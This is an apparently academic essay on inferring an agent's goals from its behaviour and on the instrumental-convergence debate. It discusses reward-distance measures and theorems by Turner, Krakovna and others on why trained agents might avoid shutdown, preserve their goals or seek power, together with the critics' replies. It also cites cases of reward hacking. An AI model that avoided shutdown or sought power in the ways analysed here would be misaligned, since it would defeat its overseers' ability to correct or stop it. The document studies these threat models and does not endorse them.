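"Any room" scores highest for the agent that picks at random, so we might say this agent's goal is to keep its options open. But we could also say "any room" is merely what A, B and C have in common, and looks like a goal only because we put it on the list.

If we have seen the agent travel only as far as the hub, and only once, both descriptions give each room a probability of 1/3. An agent that doesn't mind which room it gets picks among them at random, and if it wants one particular room, we don't know which. The predictions differ only when the agent chooses twice. An agent that wants one room goes back to it, while an agent that doesn't mind repeats its first choice a third of the time.

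"A only" is a more detailed version of "any room", and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can settle in general which of two such goals an agent has without precise definitions of the goals. Both goals in the fork example are precisely defined, but ten turns to the right still can't settle which one the agent has. We can use precise definitions to work out which observations would settle the question, but we still have to make those observations.

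Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that some brain activity in mice tracks progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice represent where they are in a structure that can lead to several outcomes, and need not represent the goal itself. If so, the mice may use the part that several goals share to guide their behaviour. That part may then be more than the observer's summary, but it still needn't be something the mice want for its own sake.

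Read more strictly, "keep options open" means that the agent values being at the hub, where it still has a choice, more than being in any room. We can't express this goal in the fork because only end states carry reward and no run ends at the hub. If we allow the goal anyway, it predicts the ten right turns perfectly, as the other goals do.

It seems reasonable to call the shared part a goal only if it predicts something that the candidate goals don't predict on their own. Arghal and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test on their language model. They used a grid with two equally short routes to the goal square, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in a matching grid without the key. The need to reach the goal square doesn't explain why the model picked up the key so often. The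 effect is too small and too specific to show that collecting keys is one of the model's goals, but an agent can evidently keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful.

### Probabilities and sets of goals

A goal-directedness score would be more informative if it were reported with how much is known about the goal. The most direct way is to give a probability for each candidate. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, mention that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already does this by inferring a distribution over rewards. In the long fork, the report would give a ratio of 768 and probabilities of 1/3 each for A, B and C and zero for the dead end. A reader could then see that the agent probably has a goal and that we don't know which of the three it is.

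The probabilities depend on the list of candidates, and leaving a broad goal off the list makes us too confident in a narrow one. If the list contains only the four end states, one choice of A makes A certain. If we add "any room" and give all five goals equal weight, the same choice makes A 75% likely and "any room" 25% likely. A then rises above 99% only after five choices of A in a row.

These probabilities also depend on a model of how goals produce behaviour, including mistakes. Skalse and Abate describe a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning this model and the reward together from the same data always admits degenerate solutions if the learner prefers whatever is simplest overall. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. So the probabilities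 can look precise even though they depend on an assumption about mistakes that the behaviour can't confirm.

An observer could also report every goal that scores close to the maximum, which requires no prior weights. If the observer counts only the ten moves to the hub and treats the choice of room as a random event, "A only", "B only", "C only" and "any room" all score 6.93. Reporting all four shows the ambiguity, which an arbitrary choice of one as the best-fitting goal would hide. "The dead end" also scores 6.93 because the agent avoids it perfectly, so the observer should use the signed score here.

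The set can be very large. Once the agent always picks A, every reward that ranks A strictly first gets the maximum of 8.03, regardless of how it ranks B, C and the dead end. We can't list infinitely many rewards, but we can describe them as all the rewards that put A first, with everything else left open. The observer also has to choose a margin. "Any room" falls short of the maximum by 1.10, so a margin of 1 excludes it and a margin of 1.2 includes it. Because MEG adds up evidence, the gap grows with every run, so a margin that suits one run won't suit a hundred.

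### What it costs to be wrong

Probabilities and sets don't distinguish minor confusions from serious ones. Suppose an agent has the fork's usual rewards of 1, 0.95, 0.4 and 0 for A, B, C and the dead end, and an assistant is supposed to take it to its favourite room. The agent loses 0.05 if the assistant guesses B and 0.6 if it guesses C. An observer split evenly between A and B has one bit of uncertainty, the same as one split evenly between A and C, but risks a much smaller loss.

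The loss also depends on where someone will use the inferred goal. If two rewards both rank A first, confusing them causes no loss while A is open but can cause a large one once A is locked. Gleave and colleagues therefore warn against judging a learned reward only by behaviour in the test environment.

Reporting the loss shows how much harm a mistake about the goal could do, which is probably what readers most want to know. But it requires a list of possible decisions and environments, and the people measuring goal-directedness may not know how others will use the result.

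### Distances between rewards

A distance between reward functions is meant to measure in advance how far apart two goals are. Doubling a reward or adding potential shaping changes its numbers without changing what the agent prefers, so subtracting one reward's numbers from the other's doesn't work. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that researchers therefore use a pseudometric, which can be zero for two rewards with different numbers. The paper builds on EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced.

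EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over some chosen set of moves:

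D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

To show what such a distance adds, we use a simpler one from the same paper, based on the correlation between the total rewards of whole runs. This simpler distance can be badly wrong when runs start in different places, but all runs in the fork start in the same place. The table compares two other rewards with the usual ones, weighting the four end states equally. Each loss is what an agent with the usual rewards would lose if someone acted on the other reward instead.

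| Other reward (A, B, C, dead end) | Loss with all rooms open | Loss with A locked | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The reward in the first row leads to different behaviour in the fork from the usual reward, but the distance between them is tiny because the disagreement hardly matters. The reward in the second row leads to the same behaviour as the usual one, but the large distance is a sign that this agreement may not last. Judged by behaviour in the fork alone, the second reward would have seemed closer to the usual one than the first. The distance also gives some support to treating "any room" as the common part of the narrower goals, since "any room" is 0.58 from each of "A only", "B only" and "C only", while these are 0.82 from one another.

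Gleave and colleagues have a similar example in a three-by-three grid. Two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy when the agent always moves where it intends, so we could mistake them for the same reward by watching the agent. But they are different, with an EPIC distance of 0.27. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a lower-reward route to stay away from a large penalty.

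A small EPIC distance also provably limits how much an agent can lose by following the optimal policy for the wrong reward, even in untested environments. The limit is often too loose to be useful as a number. It equals the distance times 16K/(1 − γ) times the size of the reward, where K depends on how well the moves used to compute the distance cover those the agents will make. With six states, three actions, γ = 0.9 and even coverage, 16K/(1 − γ) can be as high as 17,280.

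A more practical problem is which moves the data covers. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on the moves of an expert, who never goes near that spot, 0.017 on random exploration, and 0.397 on a mixture of both. Agents trained on Mirage did much worse than agents trained on the true reward, with average returns of −30.4 and −5.2. A bad goal can therefore be hard to distinguish from a good one using only data in which the agent behaves well. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that covering more moves makes EPIC evaluate a learned reward on moves it was never trained on, where its values may be wrong.

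*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the environment's dynamics to get a tighter measure of the distance between two rewards. One version replaces the reward for each move with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is, on average, than following some fixed policy from the same state. It then divides the advantages by their overall size and measures the distance between the results. This removes the effects of shaping, scale and any redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of one action. The STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in that environment the same way. The paper proves that this distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, up to constants, a guarantee that EPIC lacks. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

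In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. That is a useful improvement, but the technical choices also matter a great deal. Scaling and comparing EPIC's standardised rewards in a different way lowered its correlation to 0.052.

STARC depends on the environment's dynamics, so a distance of zero between two rewards in the environment where we watched the agent doesn't guarantee that they agree anywhere else. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing it with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, which is sensible if we know them. If we don't, EPIC is the better choice because its guarantees, though weaker, cover more environments.

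A further problem in large environments is that researchers have to estimate the distances from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly but their values were wrong. Such estimates would be good enough to tell which of two candidate goals is closer to a third, but not whether a set of near-best goals is close enough together to treat as one.

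When nobody knows the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards inferred by different methods and giving more credit to larger groups, because more methods produced them. That works only if the methods make different mistakes. If they are all given the same ten right turns and all favor narrow goals, they may all infer A only because it comes first on the list.

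## The case that most goals favour gaining power

An observer can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its goal. Suppose an agent in the fork is about to make its first move and is equally likely to want any of the four end states. The observer can expect it to go right, and will be wrong only if it wants the dead end. Many people who expect advanced AI systems to seek power apply the same reasoning to the whole world.

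The LessWrong article *instrumental convergence* compares this with watching the chess computer Deep Blue. You would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue did to know its exact next move, but you could be fairly confident that it would beat a weaker player. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a superintelligent agent's goal is to make paperclips or diamonds may still be able to predict some of the steps it will take toward that goal.

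### Bostrom's thesis

Turner and colleagues take their statement of instrumental convergence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that getting certain things would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue them. His "final goals" are terminal goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives his list as self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later work on power-seeking added keeping options open.

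Bostrom's conclusion goes further than his premise, because money can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. An agent will pursue money only if it notices the opportunity, can take it and has no quicker way to get what it wants. Turner and colleagues simplify the problem by studying optimal policies, under which an agent never misses an opportunity. They then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

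### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many rewards it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

E averages over reward functions R drawn from some distribution, and V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total over time into an average per step, so the result stays finite even when the agent discounts future reward very little.

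Suppose every state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent in a terminal state stays there for ever and gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average of one draw, or 1/2. If the agent can either stay put or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is the average of the better of two draws, or 2/3. In Turner and colleagues' third example, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back, so it can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step. With γ = 0.9, its POWER is 0.59.

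We can do the same for the fork if we let the agent stay in its end state forever. The dead end has a POWER of 1/2. The hub has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, and with 99 rooms it would have a POWER of 0.99. One action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, so going right seeks POWER compared with going left.

A patient agent gains or loses little POWER from a move it can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each be reached from the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Large differences therefore arise at choices that are hard to undo, such as the left turn in the fork.

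The POWER values depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible reward gives 1 for being in the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has more POWER than the hub. Anyone who says the hub gives the agent more power has to explain why we should prefer the uniform distribution to this one.

### Counting rearranged rewards

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements. A rearrangement keeps the same list of rewards but can change which states get them. An action is favoured "for most" reward functions if, for every list of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

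In the fork, suppose the dead end has the single highest of the four rewards, so going left is the only optimal first move. If we swap its reward with room A's, A has the highest reward and the agent should go right. Swapping with B or C also makes going right optimal. The three swaps produce three different arrangements, because each puts the highest reward in a different room. Two different starting arrangements can't produce the same result either, because repeating a swap undoes it. So for every arrangement of the rewards that favours left, at least three favour right.

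| Values to hand out | Different arrangements | Only left is optimal | Only right is optimal | Both are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.95, 0.4, 0 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proof makes no assumption about how the rewards are drawn. It applies to every list of four values, including one that a designer has written down and knows exactly. However, it supports only limited conclusions about that designer's agent, because it covers all arrangements of the values together and the designer chose just one.

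### The general theorems

Turner and colleagues extend this argument to larger environments by comparing whole futures, each described by how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. Suppose that, after relabelling some states, the futures open to the agent after action *a* include all those open after action *b*. Two results then hold for any discount factor.

For most reward distributions, action *a* leads to at least as much POWER as action *b* if the agent can't return to its present state after taking *b*. Action *a* is also optimal at least as often as *b* if the agent can reach the states that follow *a* or *b* only by taking one of those actions now. If *a* also allows an extra future that would be the single best one for some reward, the tendency towards *a* is strict.

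The match between futures has to be exact, and in the fork it isn't. An agent that goes left is in the dead end after one step, while an agent that goes right spends a step at the hub before it reaches a room. Relabelling the states can't remove that extra step. If the hub has its own reward, a very impatient agent compares the hub with the dead end and ignores the rooms, so it is as likely to go left as right. We avoided this problem in our proof only by assuming that no state except the end state carries reward.

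Another theorem in the same paper does cover the fork. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so all that matters is the state, or the repeating cycle of states, in which the agent ends up. If one set of possible endings contains a relabelled copy of another, ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions. This holds if the endings in the two sets share no states with any other ending that could be best for some reward. In the fork, the larger set contains the three rooms and the smaller one only the dead end.

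Turner and colleagues are most interested in what this implies about shutdown, which designers often represent as a terminal state. When Pac-Man dies, the game stays on a "game over" screen for ever, but if he stays alive he can reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour avoiding the nearest ghost, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

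The theorem concerns where agents end up and implies little about the states they pass through. A robot that could idle for ever in the middle of a room will tend not to settle there, but it may well cross that spot. But an agent can't leave shutdown once it has entered it, so an agent that tends not to end up shut down must avoid shutdown altogether.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

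Real agents are seldom optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument still applies if an agent's decision-making can be retargeted. This means that changing some setting, such as the utility function, redirects the agent from one kind of outcome to another.

Suppose Pac-Man can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows how many of the six make Pac-Man more likely to survive than to die under various decision rules.

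| How the agent decides | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses with Boltzmann probabilities | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

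The agent that accepts any outcome worth at least 3 is a satisficer, a kind of agent that researchers have sometimes hoped would be safer than a maximiser. In four of the six assignments, the ghost and one fruit are both good enough, so Pac-Man has an even chance of surviving. In the other two, only the two fruits are good enough, so he survives for certain. No assignment makes him more likely to die than to survive. Averaged over all six, his chance of survival is two thirds, the same as for the maximiser.

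Turner and Tadepalli's general result depends on how many ways the agent can be redirected. Suppose each setting that makes the agent prefer death can be rearranged in *n* ways that make it prefer survival, and that all the resulting settings are different. Then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings make survival at least as likely as death. This applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. It doesn't apply to the agent that always goes to the ghost, because changing the utilities doesn't change what that agent does.

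The original theorems guaranteed only that at least half of the rearrangements favoured the larger set. Turner and colleagues had asked whether more options would strengthen this guarantee, and Turner and Tadepalli show that they do. In a toy environment from the first paper, the agent can end up in a terminal state or stay for good in any of three other states. Since three of these four outcomes avoid the terminal state, avoiding it is optimal for at least three quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function, if the agent cares about average reward. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

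The argument depends on the agent valuing outcomes rather than actions. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins on a platform with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down. Suppose that any other action would be fatal. If the agent's rewards are for actions, four of the five actions it could value most would kill it, so most reward settings lead to death. If its rewards are for where it ends up, most settings make it climb down, because it can reach almost nowhere without doing so. This is another reason to keep rewards for actions out of the fork.

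The agent must also be able to reach the outcomes. The game contains keys, swords, torches and amulets, but only a key is available in the first room. For an agent that picks the best items it can get, at least three quarters of the rearrangements of the items' values favour leaving the room. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never reaches that key, so it never learns what any item is worth, and no change to the values can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a method is useful largely when it can train agents for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power should grow as agents become more capable.

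### Agents shaped by training

Training rules out goals that would have made the agent behave differently during training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study the remaining goals, which they call the training-compatible goal set. This set contains the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level behave identically until someone moves the coin.

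Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of the compatible goals, chosen at random. They then put it in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it didn't visit in training. Suppose shutting down is optimal for some compatible goal. The agent gets the reward for the shutdown state once, but it could return again and again to some other state *s*. Let *V* be the discounted number of times it could visit *s*. Since shutting down is optimal,

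r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(s).

If we swap the two rewards, the agent can get *V* × *r*(shutdown) by staying on and only *r*(*s*) by shutting down. As long as *V* is greater than 1 and no reward is negative, staying on is now better. If the swap works for *n* states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

More patient agents have more such states. With γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever has a *V* above 1 if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

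This argument's prediction depends on goal ambiguity. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of unfamiliar states, so all rearrangements of those rewards remain in the set, and most of them favour staying on. But this requires that the agent couldn't have reached those states during training. If it could have and chose not to, its behaviour is evidence about their rewards. For example, an agent trained in the fork that always goes to room A has never visited B, but its choice shows that B is worth no more than A.

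Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and would like others to relax them. The assumption that rewards are never negative matters a lot. The agent gets the shutdown reward only once, so an agent that loses a point at every step does best by shutting down immediately. The assumption that training picks evenly among the compatible goals is also doubtful, since a training process may strongly favour simple goals or goals close to what the designers intended. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, so their result can't be used to show that it has one.

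### What the counts leave out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" counts every rearrangement equally, although some are more likely to be used than others. A designer who knows the layout of the fork and wants the agent to go left can choose one of the six arrangements that favour left. The other 18 are then no reason to expect the agent to go right. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may find it hard to write rewards without bad incentives. This is plausible when the world is too complicated for the designer to tell which arrangements are safe, but the theorems don't establish this claim about designers.

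Seeking POWER can also be a detour. In one of their counterexamples, one exit leads to a state from which the agent can reach three lasting outcomes, and another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniformly drawn rewards, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second a POWER of 2/3. Yet the exit with less POWER is optimal for two thirds of rewards, because it is the quicker route to either of those two outcomes. POWER averages how much an agent could get across goals, so a state that is very useful for a few goals can have high POWER even if a greater number of goals slightly favour going elsewhere.

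The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader picking a winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader therefore has the power to win the lottery. They suggest calculating POWER from the policies an agent actually knows how to find. This can reverse the comparison between two states. For example, one door might lead to two outcomes and another to three, two of which require finding a single right action among an astronomical number. The second door gives more power to an agent that knows everything, but the first gives more to any other agent.

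Both papers say their results don't prove that real AI systems will seek power. Philosophers have gone further. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't establish a claim strong enough to support fears of catastrophe.

### Reasoning backwards from behaviour

The theorems start from an agent with some goal and conclude that it will probably keep its options open. An observer who sees a system keep its options open may be tempted to reason the other way and conclude that it has a goal. By Bayes' rule,

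P(goal | keeps options) = P(keeps options | goal) × P(goal) / P(keeps options).

The theorems help with only one of these terms, the probability that an agent with a goal keeps its options open, and only if the rearranged rewards are equally likely. The denominator also depends on how often systems without a goal keep their options open, which the theorems don't address.

Suppose an observer gives a system a 10% chance of having a goal. The observer then sees it go right at the fork. If the system has a goal, each end state is equally likely to be that goal.

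| What a system without a goal would do | Its chance of going right with 3 rooms | Chance of a goal after a right turn, 3 rooms | Chance of a goal after a right turn, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose each action at random | 50% | 14% | 18% |
| Choose an end state at random and go there | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Always turn right | 100% | 8% | 10% |

With 99 rooms, 99% of goals favour going right, so an agent with a goal is nearly certain to go right. Seeing an agent go right is still only weak evidence that it has a goal, and if the alternative is a habit of turning right, it is slight evidence against one. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low keeps its options open very reliably, but if its manufacturer programmed that response directly, we can't infer from it whether the machine has goals.

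Turner and Tadepalli's extension shows that agents tend to stay alive whether they maximise utility, minimise it or pick outcomes at random. We can therefore expect a wider range of systems to survive, but seeing one survive is weaker evidence of what kind it is.

An agent that picks outcomes at random still has to be able to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. Random turns would rarely get a driver far, so a long and difficult route can be strong evidence that a system is steering towards something. The ten correct turns, for example, favoured a goal by 768 to 1, but gave only 0.415 bits about which one. Such a route can't show whether the system cares about the destination or just picked it at random.

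For a system that does have a goal, Bayes' rule also limits how much an action can raise the probability of any particular goal. Let *q* be the probability that an agent with an unknown goal takes a certain action. For any particular goal *g*,

P(g | action) = P(action | g) × P(g) / q ≤ P(g) / q,

because P(action | g) can't be more than 1. With 99 rooms, *q* is 0.99, so a right turn raises the probability that the agent wants room A only from 1% to 1.01%. The limit holds whatever weights we give the goals and however many mistakes the agent makes. Whenever we can predict an action with 99% confidence without knowing the goal, seeing that action can't raise the probability of any goal by more than about a hundredth of its previous value.

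The action can still make some goals much less likely, as a right turn does for the goal of reaching the dead end. Similarly, if a system prevents its operators from shutting it down, they have good evidence that shutdown conflicts with its goals, but very little evidence about what it would pursue while it stays on.

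## The case that power-seeking cannot be predicted without knowing the goal

An agent in the fork goes right with probability 0.75 if it is equally likely to want each of the four end states, but with probability 0.1 if it has a 0.9 chance of wanting the dead end. The layout of the fork is the same in both cases. Critics of the power-seeking argument mostly accept the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but they deny that we can choose between these two probabilities without knowing something about the agent's goals.

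### How strong a claim the argument needs

Thorstad separates Bostrom's premise, that some things are useful for a wide range of goals, from Bostrom's conclusion, that many agents would probably pursue those things. He distinguishes both from a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would probably pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on this stronger claim, and Thorstad thinks the theorems are far from establishing it.

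Agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice some of them for another. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that useful resources may also take too long to get. A billion dollars would be useful, but for most people the money isn't worth the time it would take to get it. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to assume a single overriding goal, while living things constantly make trade-offs.

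We can add a cost to the fork. Draw the four rewards uniformly from 0 to 1, and suppose that going right costs the agent c, either because the route is slow or because it harms someone the agent cares about. The agent goes right only if the best room beats the dead end by more than c. With n rooms, the probability of this is

n/(n + 1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

| Cost of going right | Chance of going right, 3 rooms | Chance of going right, 99 rooms |
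|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |

With three rooms, a penalty of about a quarter of the range of rewards makes the two directions equally likely, while with 99 rooms the penalty must be nearly half the range. More options make the tendency harder to overcome, but an agent that cares even moderately about people would assign a very large penalty to disempowering them.

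Some defenders reply that resources and technology would cost a superintelligent agent very little. Gallow answers that a cost to an agent is something it doesn't want, so these defenders are already assuming something about the agent's desires.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a better reply. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as to be averse to it. Suppose that going right lowers the reward by 0.3 for half of all agents and raises it by 0.3 for the other half. With three rooms, the first group goes right 45% of the time and the second 94%, for an average of 70%. Agents still tend to go right, but only because we assumed the two groups were the same size. Developers who train an AI system to avoid harming people are trying to make aversion much more common than attraction.

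Thorstad also argues that the theorems support a different step of the argument. They suggest that an agent would resist being shut down, which answers people who propose switching off an AI that is trying to disempower humanity, but they don't explain why an AI would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Keeping options open might not even favour a world without people because, as Gallow points out, other agents tend to force more decisions on us, so a future without them could contain fewer choices.

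### What random desires would predict

Gallow concedes to the defenders that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that we should treat them as a random draw. Each world, meaning a complete way things could go, gets a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The expected number is the same for every world, our uncertainty is symmetric around it, and learning one world's number gives us no information about the others.

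It follows that, for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. A reader of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that this result compares single plans, whereas instrumental convergence concerns what most of the best plans have in common. The fork shows that this distinction is right. The agent is equally likely to prefer the dead end or room A, and each of the four complete plans is best a quarter of the time. But three of the four begin by going right, so the best plan begins by going right three quarters of the time.

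Gallow had already told the same reader that there are two opposing biases. Plans that lead to more choices have the advantage of numbers, but they may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. The second bias arises because the value of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages are seldom extreme. A gamble is therefore less likely than a sure thing to be the best option, and also less likely to be the worst. If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to

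√(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This equals 1 for a sure thing and 1/2 for an even gamble among four worlds. In Gallow's illustration, with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, the agent chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's more complicated example, but we can work out that in the fork, uncertainty can weaken the tendency to go right but can't reverse it. If each room is an even gamble among four outcomes of its own and the dead end is certain, the agent goes left 35% of the time instead of 25%. Making the rooms more uncertain can't raise this above 50%, because the dead end has to beat all three rooms and beats any one of them only half the time. If the dead end is the gamble and the rooms are certain, the agent goes left 17% of the time. Gallow proves that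 each of n available acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so with four plans the agent goes left at least 12.5% of the time.

The bias towards having more choices can be very large. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are 100 prizes and the agent must take one, it waits on the first day 99% of the time, because only one of its 100 possible plans takes the first prize. Gallow finds a bias in the same direction whether the agent commits to a plan at the start or makes a new decision each day, although the size may differ.

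An agent can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If the game allows ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with roulette. An agent that picked evenly among these plans would survive only about 47% of the time. The example is somewhat artificial, because the safe option leaves the agent with nothing more to decide, whereas in real life staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices than dying does.

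Gallow supports only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of present goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires can lead to two possible worlds, and changing them can lead to only one. If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

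Gallow repeatedly warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to pick it. This warning is fair for any one plan in a long list, such as exterminating humanity, but weaker against a prediction about a first step that most plans share, such as going right in the fork. Tarsney thinks the exact size of the tendency is in a sense beside the point, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying enough. He would rather know how often such an agent would seek power when it could easily fail and would lose a lot by failing.

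The figures for the fork also assume that the agent cares only about where it ends up. Gallow thinks real agents may also care about what they do. An agent in the dead end still picks one of three useless actions. If it can value each of these differently, there are six possible histories, three on each side of the fork, and an agent with random desires goes right only half the time. Defenders can reply that the dangerous goals are about outcomes, which seems reasonable but is an assumption about the agent's goals.

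### Whether counting goals tells us about training

Turner and colleagues' theorems compare a reward function with its rearrangements. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so the rearrangements don't affect what it does. He argues that they matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it makes him hardly any more likely to have become a criminal.

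How strong this objection is depends on what happens to the weights when we add options. The table shows the chance of going right under three assumptions about training.

| How likely training makes the dead end as a goal | Chance of going right, 3 rooms | Chance of going right, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| As likely as any one room | 75% | 99% |
| Ten times as likely as any one room | 23% | 91% |
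| 90% likely, however many rooms there are | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, training strongly favours the dead end, but enough extra rooms still outweigh it. In the third row, extra rooms only divide the remaining 10% into smaller shares. Thorstad's example of the old lady is like the third row. The counting argument requires a case closer to the first two rows, and we can't tell from the layout of the fork which row is right.

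The defenders' best reply is Krakovna and Kramar's result about the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. If the agent is sufficiently patient, the fork is new to it, and the dead end means shutdown, at least 75% of those goals favour going right. This answers the complaint that the theorems take no account of training. But to predict what the agent will do, the defenders have to assume that training is equally likely to produce any of those goals, so the first row applies again. If training usually makes agents willing to be shut down, even in new situations, the third row is a better guide.

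Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. Researchers wanted one system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top when it let go. The system instead stood the red brick on its end and let it fall. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring chests. But Thorstad argues that these were simple systems making limited mistakes, and that misalignment can be as minor as being slightly too fond of green tea. The argument for catastrophe depends on systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that want something else so much that it outweighs the harm.

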